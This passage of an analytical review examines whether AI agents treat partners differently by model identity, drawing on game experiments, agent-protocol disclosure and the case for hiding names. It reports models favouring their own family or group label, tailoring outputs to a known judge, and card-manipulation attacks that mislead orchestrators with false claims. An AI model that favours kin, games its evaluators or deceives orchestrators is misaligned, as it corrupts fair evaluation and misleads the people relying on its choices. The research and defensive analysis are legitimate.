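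Dietrich ran the version with visible names twice under identical conditions, as a comparison for two ways of hiding the names. The difference between these runs gives a sense of how much of the effect could be noise. Their averages differed by 0.062 for Gemini and 0.037 for the mixed group, more than the supposed effect of identity in either case. Only the GPT-5.2 effect is clearly larger than the difference between its repeated runs.

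The models moved towards their peers in every version, with or without names. In this system, the content of the peers' messages had far more effect than the peers' identities. Each model had a fixed role, such as critic, which may have given it less opportunity to favour related models than Del Giudice and colleagues' games did.

### Playing against one's own name

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested what happens when a model believes that its opponent is itself. They used a public goods game with 20 rounds. In each round, both players receive 10 points and decide how many to put into a shared pot, which then grows by 60% and is split equally. If a player contributes C points and the two contribute T in total, the player's gain is

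(10 − C) + 1.6T/2.

A player gets back only 0.8 of each point they contribute, so a selfish player contributes nothing. But if both contribute everything, each ends the round with 16 points instead of 10.

GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3 235B, 100 times for each combination of instructions. Each model's prompt named the opponent as either "another AI agent" or, falsely, the model itself. The table gives the average change in contribution per round when the model's own name replaced "another AI agent", for games in which both players had the same goal.

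| Model | Common good, original prompt | Common good, reworded prompt | Own gain, original prompt | Own gain, reworded prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | −0.5 | +3.0 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | −0.3 | +3.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +0.4 | +2.0 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | −2.8 | −0.1 | +2.6 | −0.6 |

With the original prompt, models gave less to a supposed copy of themselves when their goal was the common good, and more when their goal was their own gain. These changes are large on a ten-point scale. For three of the four models, a gap of 2–3 points appeared in the first round, before the players had any history to respond to.

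With the reworded prompt, most of the effect disappeared and some of it reversed. Long and Teplica had also stopped reminding the models of their opponent's name every round and stopped asking for their reasoning, so it isn't clear which change was responsible. In a third study, four real copies of one model played together. Claude Sonnet 4 contributed up to 2.5 points more to the common good when it was given its own name, whereas in the two-player games it had contributed slightly less. A model's own name can clearly change its behaviour, but we can't predict the direction from these results.

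Some of the confusion may come from models not recognising their own names. The prompt told Claude Sonnet 4 that it was playing Claude Sonnet 4, but in one game it wrote that "this suggests I'm playing against another AI". In such a game, including the model's name may have made little difference to how it understood the prompt.

### A stranger who decides alike

Models may treat copies of themselves differently more because a copy is likely to make the same decision than because of its identity. Za and colleagues tested this explanation on seven frontier models, across more than 200,000 decisions. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices matched their own as with a copy whose choices did. The researchers conclude that apparent self-recognition in these games is an inference about how closely two players' decisions are linked.

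The prisoner's dilemma shows why such a link could make a model cooperate. Let p be the chance that the partner makes the same choice as the agent. With the payoffs above, the agent can expect

- 3p points if it cooperates
- p + 5(1 − p) points if it defects.

Cooperating is better when p is greater than 5/7, or about 71%. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is rational, since the agent's choice doesn't cause its partner's. But a model that reasons this way needs only an estimate of p. It has reason to raise that estimate if it learns that its partner is a copy, or a stranger that makes decisions the way it does.

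This accounts well for half of Long and Teplica's original result. In their game, a selfish player should contribute if it expects its partner to match each contributed point with a probability above 25%, because it gets back 0.8 from its own point and another 0.8 if its partner matches it. That fits the higher contributions from models pursuing their own gain, but it doesn't explain why models pursuing the common good gave less to a supposed copy.

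The explanation also fits poorly with the experiments on conformity. A model that has already worked out the right answer should treat a wrong answer from its own family as suspect, because models that think alike should have reached the right one too. Being in Group Blue doesn't indicate how anyone will answer. Reactions to labels therefore seem to have at least one other source, perhaps the many examples in human writing of people trusting their own group.

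In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested what two instances of the same model can achieve when each makes one choice without communicating and is told that the other player runs the same model. They scored 13 models from −1 for the worst joint result to +1 for the best. A score of 0 marks the worst result in which both players follow the same strategy and neither could do better by changing its choice alone.

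Gemini 3.5 Flash got a perfect score in five of the seven game types, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four. Many smaller models did well when both players gained by making the same choice. When the players had to choose differently, three of Google's Gemma models scored below −0.5, because both copies of the model tended to pick the same option.

Sinishaw and colleagues interpret this as models partly using the knowledge that they share an identity. But they did not run the games without that information. Two copies of a model will tend to make the same choice whether or not they know they are copies, so some of the scores might have been the same if the models had been told nothing about the other player.

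### Names the models could not have known

None of these studies were designed to test names from after a model's training cutoff. Soffer and colleagues used "GPT" as the only outside family, and that name was certainly in every model's training data. Long and Teplica used the models' own names. Sinishaw and colleagues told each model that its partner was the same model, but didn't name it.

Two studies happened to include models too new for the other models to know. In Choi and colleagues' case studies, these were Llama 3.3, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3. In Dietrich's mixed group, Gemini 2.5 Flash saw scores from GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both released months after it. However, Dietrich reports only the average for the whole group, and Choi and colleagues do not compare older partners with newer ones.

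The colours come closest to a proper test, because a model can't have learned how "teal" agents behave. Models still sided with agents of their own colour and discounted the others. This suggests a name from after the cutoff would also be enough to divide agents into groups, at least when several of them share it. It doesn't show how an agent would treat a single partner whose name no other agent shares.

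In the experiments on group labels, the researchers also told each model which group it belonged to, which made the task easier than it would be in practice. An agent that isn't told has to rely on what it believes about itself. For example, an agent running on GLM-4.5, which often called itself Claude in Bai and colleagues' test, might treat Claude Haiku 5.5 as a member of its own family.

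## Whether a partner's identity matters more as models gain search

Choi and colleagues expect interlocutor awareness to become "increasingly relevant" as more models gain online search. Their argument takes up one sentence of the paper, but it contains three premises and a conclusion:

1. Models deal with partners released after their own knowledge cutoff.
2. Search lets them learn what those partners are like.
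3. A model that has learned this treats its partner differently.
4. Identity-aware behaviour will therefore become more important.

The models in the paper's case studies were told their partners' names but had no search tool, so the case studies test only part of the argument. The word "increasingly" also makes the conclusion a claim about a trend, but all three premises could be true today without identity mattering more next year than it does now.

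### How many partners are too new to know

Suppose developers release models at a steady rate, each model stays in use for L months, and an agent meets every model in use equally often. The models in use today then came out over the past L months. If the agent's own cutoff was a months ago, anything released since then is too new for it to know. The share of its partners that are unfamiliar is

a / L, up to a maximum of 100%.

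Anthropic has promised to keep Claude Fable 5 available for at least a year after its release, so 12 months is a plausible value for L. If a model were released ten months after its cutoff, a typical delay until 2025, 83% of its partners on the first day would be newer than its training data. With the five-month delay common in 2026, 42% would be.

The share then rises as the model ages. If the model also stays in use for L months and came out d months after its cutoff, the average over its whole time in use is

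1 − (L − d)² / (2L²).

| Delay from cutoff to release | Unfamiliar on release day | Average over 12 months in use |
|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 83% | 99% |
| 5 months | 42% | 83% |
| 3 months | 25% | 72% |
| None | 0% | 50% |

Cutting the delay between a model's training cutoff and its release from ten months to five halves the share of unfamiliar partners on release day but lowers the average share by only 16 percentage points. Even if a model were released on its cutoff date, half of its partners would be unfamiliar to it on average.

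The assumptions are crude. If models stayed in use for two years, a five-month delay would make only 21% of partners unfamiliar on release day. If developers released 10% more models each month than the month before, the figure for a 12-month lifetime would rise from 42% to 56%, because more of the models in use would be recent. Users who switch quickly to new models would raise it further. The estimate also counts Claude Haiku 5.5 as unfamiliar to a model trained on a lot of text about earlier Claude models, although that model can at least make a guess about Haiku 5.5.

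Still, on any reasonable estimates, a large share of partners are too new for a model to know, so the first premise holds. The trend supports Choi and colleagues less, because delays have become shorter. New models therefore start out knowing more of their partners than models did in 2025, and need search somewhat less.

### How often search would inform a model

For search to inform an agent about a new partner, the agent has to know which model the partner is, decide to search for it, and get an accurate result. The chance of all three is

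P(informed) = P(identity known) × P(search, if known) × P(accurate result, if searched).

The inputs below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for this task. The 0.15 is close to the accuracy Choi and colleagues reported on newer targets, and the 0.8 is within the range of chatbots' accuracy on same-day news. The 0.5 is little more than a guess, because some models searched for most unfamiliar facts and others for almost none.

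| Situation | Identity known | Search | Accurate result | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner gives its name | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 36% |
| Agent infers identity from the text | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6% |
| Agent infers identity, search never fails | 0.15 | 1 | 1 | 15% |
| Partner gives its name, search never fails | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 90% |

Disclosure matters more here than search alone. An agent with perfect search but no name to look up is informed about 15% of new partners, less than half as many as an agent with mediocre search whose partners give their names. Without search, an agent would have to guess from the name, so disclosure and search each help most when combined with the other.

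The best current models would correctly name a large lab far more than 15% of the time, but they almost never name the exact version of a new model. An agent that correctly infers "Anthropic" can look up the company's current models, but the search will return several with different strengths and prices, and won't show which one the agent is dealing with.

With 42% of partners unfamiliar, an agent using search would learn something about roughly 15% of all its partners if they gave their names (0.42 × 0.36), and 2.5% if it had to infer their identities.

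Even a correct name and an accurate page may not describe the partner well, because companies can run the same model in different ways. Parikh tested 15 services offering DeepSeek V4 Flash. At 11, the model reasoned before answering on at least 99% of requests, at three it never did, and at one it did on 38%. Someone may also have added instructions that neither side can see. A one-line question used 12 input tokens with GPT-4o but 1,247 with Grok 4.7, so Grok apparently received more than a thousand tokens that Parikh had not sent.

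### Whether agent protocols name the model

The answer depends heavily on whether partners state which model they run on. Agents from different companies increasingly communicate through shared protocols, but the best-known ones have no standard place to name the model.

Google released the Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A, in April 2025 so that agents could find one another and delegate tasks. Each agent has a card, a small file at a standard web address. Another agent, often called the orchestrator, reads the card to decide whether to use the agent it describes. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) lists the card's 14 fields, eight of which are required. The fields include the agent's name, description, skills and version, but not its underlying model.

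Two of the fields could mislead an agent trying to find out which model another agent runs on. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for programmers, defines "version" as the agent's version, such as 1.0.0, and "provider" as the organisation that offers the agent. A hotel chain's booking agent would list the chain as its provider whether it ran on Claude, GPT or Gemini.

The omission fits the protocol's design. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* includes "opaque execution" among its principles, meaning that agents work from each other's declared capabilities and don't need to share their internal thoughts, plans or tools. On this view, the provider chooses the underlying model and can replace it without telling anyone.

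A developer can still put the model's name in the card's description, a message's metadata or a protocol extension. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) lists four official example extensions: Secure Passport, Timestamp, Traceability and Agent Gateway Protocol. None appears to be meant for naming the model.

The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect models to tools and data, has a field for the model's name, but its maintainers are phasing out sampling, the feature that contains it. Sampling lets a server, the program that provides a tool, request text from a language model through the user's application. According to the protocol's *Sampling* (2026) page, the server can request a particular model, but the application may substitute one from another company, such as Gemini 1.5 Pro for Claude 3 Sonnet. The reply includes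 the name of the model that wrote it, so the server can detect the substitution.

The maintainers deprecated sampling in the July 2026 version of the protocol and advised developers to call the model companies' own interfaces instead. Developers who do this know which model their server uses because they chose it, but the server no longer receives any information about the model on the user's side. Sampling will remain in the specification for at least a year. During that time, a server that uses it still receives the name of the user's model, but might not pass that name on to any language model.

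A directory of agents can disclose more. The guide to agent records from AGNTCY, an agent-directory project, includes an extension called "LLM Configuration", where developers can give details of the language model behind an agent. So a standard format for disclosure is possible, though developers don't have to use this one.

Public cards are also still rare. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues checked 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 cards, about one for every 116,000 domains. Counting how many of their descriptions name a model would be an easy way to measure voluntary disclosure. With the inputs above, if 20% of new partners gave their names and agents had to infer the rest, an agent would be informed about 12% of them.

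Agents can learn their partners' model names more easily inside a single company's system. The system Dietrich studied passes model names between its parts along with scores and reasons, unless someone removes them. Del Giudice and colleagues point out that names can also reach agents through system prompts, agent names and message headers. But whoever built such a system chose the models and could give each agent a description of its partners, as Google did with its skill file. Search would be most useful between companies, where an agent doesn't know its partner and the protocols leave out the partner's model.

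### Whether a disclosed name is true

A2A lets providers sign their cards cryptographically. A valid signature shows who published a card and that nobody has altered it since, but Guirao Aguilera and colleagues stress that the card's claims can still be false. They describe ten ways to manipulate a card. One of these, ranking manipulation, uses boasts such as "industry-leading" to make an orchestrator more likely to choose the agent. Naming a famous model could have the same effect, especially on orchestrators that associate good work with a few famous model families.

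The researchers also tested language models as judges of whether a card was safe. When they inserted attacks into real cards, the best judge caught 97.0% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1.7% of harmless cards. On a separate set of invented cards, nine judges each caught between 25.8% and 92.3% of the attacks. A false model name would probably be harder to catch than most of these attacks, because "Runs on Claude Haiku 5.5" is an ordinary statement that a judge reading only the card cannot check.

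Questioning the agent is a better check. Parikh's one-word questions can confirm a stated model for a few cents, once someone has collected a profile of that model. But a mismatch doesn't always clearly indicate substitution. One of the four mismatches Parikh found was on Mistral's own service, where the answers looked more like those of a later Mistral model, although the match changed between runs.

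Kang and Diponegoro describe the public registries in ERC-8004, a draft standard for agents on the Ethereum blockchain. Users can leave signed ratings of an agent there, and independent checkers can record what they have verified. A new partner could use the ratings to learn how an agent has behaved, but not which model it runs on. The ratings would go out of date without warning if the provider changed the model and kept the agent's name.

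### Whether informed models would behave differently

No published experiment seems to have let a model search for information about its partner and then measured whether it treated that partner differently. The evidence for the third premise comes from experiments in which researchers told the model its partner's name. Much of that evidence concerns reactions that need no information about the partner, such as siding with agents of the same colour.

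Reacting to a label and adapting to a partner's traits would increase for different reasons. If more agents disclosed their models, reactions to labels could become more common even if no agent searched. To adapt to a new partner, an agent needs the partner to disclose its model, and then has to search successfully for information about that model and act sensibly on it. Choi and colleagues' argument is about adaptation, for which there is less evidence.

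An agent can often learn what it needs by observing its partner's behaviour, as in the repeated games. Looking up a partner helps most when there is no time for that, such as when an agent must decide whether to send confidential files to a stranger.

### What could strengthen or weaken the trend

Future models will have been trained on the output of today's models, so by 2028 a new model may recognise Claude Haiku 5.5 as easily as current models recognise older GPT models. This will help it recognise partners that are old by then, but not those released after its own training cutoff. The formula gives the same share of these newer partners whatever the year.

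Models are also becoming more alike in some respects, partly through distillation. If Kimi K3 writes like Claude, an agent will find it harder to infer who made it, although small differences in style survive, since Parikh's one-word questions still work. This makes disclosure more valuable as long as the models still behave differently, as they did when Affonso tested their willingness to cooperate. Identity would matter less only if models also became alike in how they treat their partners and what they get wrong.

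Search becomes more useful as new versions make old information unreliable. A profile of a single version stays fairly accurate. Parikh sampled 14 models again weeks to three months later, and their favourite answers were the same for 89% of questions. But a successor can behave very differently, as OpenAI's Mini models did when they became increasingly uncooperative. An agent that relies on what it learned about a model family in training will therefore misjudge new versions more often as developers release them faster. A current page about the exact version could correct those mistakes.

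Shorter delays work against the trend, and routinely hiding names would too. Developers and protocol designers can change disclosure more easily than the other factors, so whether identity comes to matter more depends partly on whether they think agents should know their partners' identities.

### The case for hiding names

Family labels divided the agents in Del Giudice and colleagues' games and made each success take 1.5 to 2.2 times as many tokens. The researchers recommend showing agents only descriptions of each other's relevant capabilities, while the orchestrator keeps the model names to assign tasks, find faults and establish responsibility.

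They did not test capability descriptions, but colours divided groups in their results, so "strong at mathematics" might too when several agents share the description. Giving each agent its own description might avoid this. Agents in the unlabelled games voted for individuals, so they could still tell one another apart, and this did not divide them by family.

The case for hiding names is clearer in evaluations. A model that knows who will judge it can write for that judge, and Choi and colleagues recommend anonymising models during evaluation. They also raise a security concern, because models that adapted more to a named judge tended to gain more from knowing the name of a model they were trying to trick into giving harmful answers (a correlation of 0.394). This evidence is weak, since a correlation of that size would need about 25 models to be statistically significant and they tested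 far fewer.

Names may need to be removed from every place they appear. In Dietrich's system, models saw names both on their peers' scores and on the fact-checking model's report. Hiding only the names on the scores made a difference of at most 0.018, less than hiding both did. Dietrich concludes that partial anonymisation can make a biased system look unbiased. But even the larger differences were mostly within the noise, so the names on the scores may have had little effect.

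Writing style can also identify a model even when its name is removed. Choi and colleagues ask whether developers should standardise their models to prevent this. Standardising how models write would make them harder to identify, but they would still differ in how good they are at arithmetic and how willing they are to cooperate. Agents would have fewer clues to those differences.

### The case for disclosing them

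An agent has good reason to want its partner's name when a mistake would be serious and it has no history with the partner. The name lets it look up known faults and choose a different partner if necessary. The name also helps the agent judge how much weight to give its partner's check of its work. Two copies of one model tend to make the same choice, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated models.

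People also need to know which model an agent uses. If a faulty model version causes errors in several companies' systems, investigators have to find out which agents were using it. A protocol could record each agent's model name for them in a log that agents don't read.

Evaluators may need to test agents both with and without names. If agents will see each other's names when deployed, an anonymous test could miss favouritism or tailored behaviour that the names cause. Running the same test both ways would measure the effect directly.

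The best compromise seems to be to tell whoever chooses the partners which model each agent uses, but hide this from the agents that work together. Del Giudice and colleagues' proposal does this, and A2A could support it with an optional field that the orchestrator reads but does not pass on. But the orchestrator is often a language model too, and it might favour agents from its own family when it assigns tasks, just as the agents in the games favoured candidates who shared their label. A simple safeguard would be to have ordinary software match tasks to models using measured results, so that no language model sees the names.
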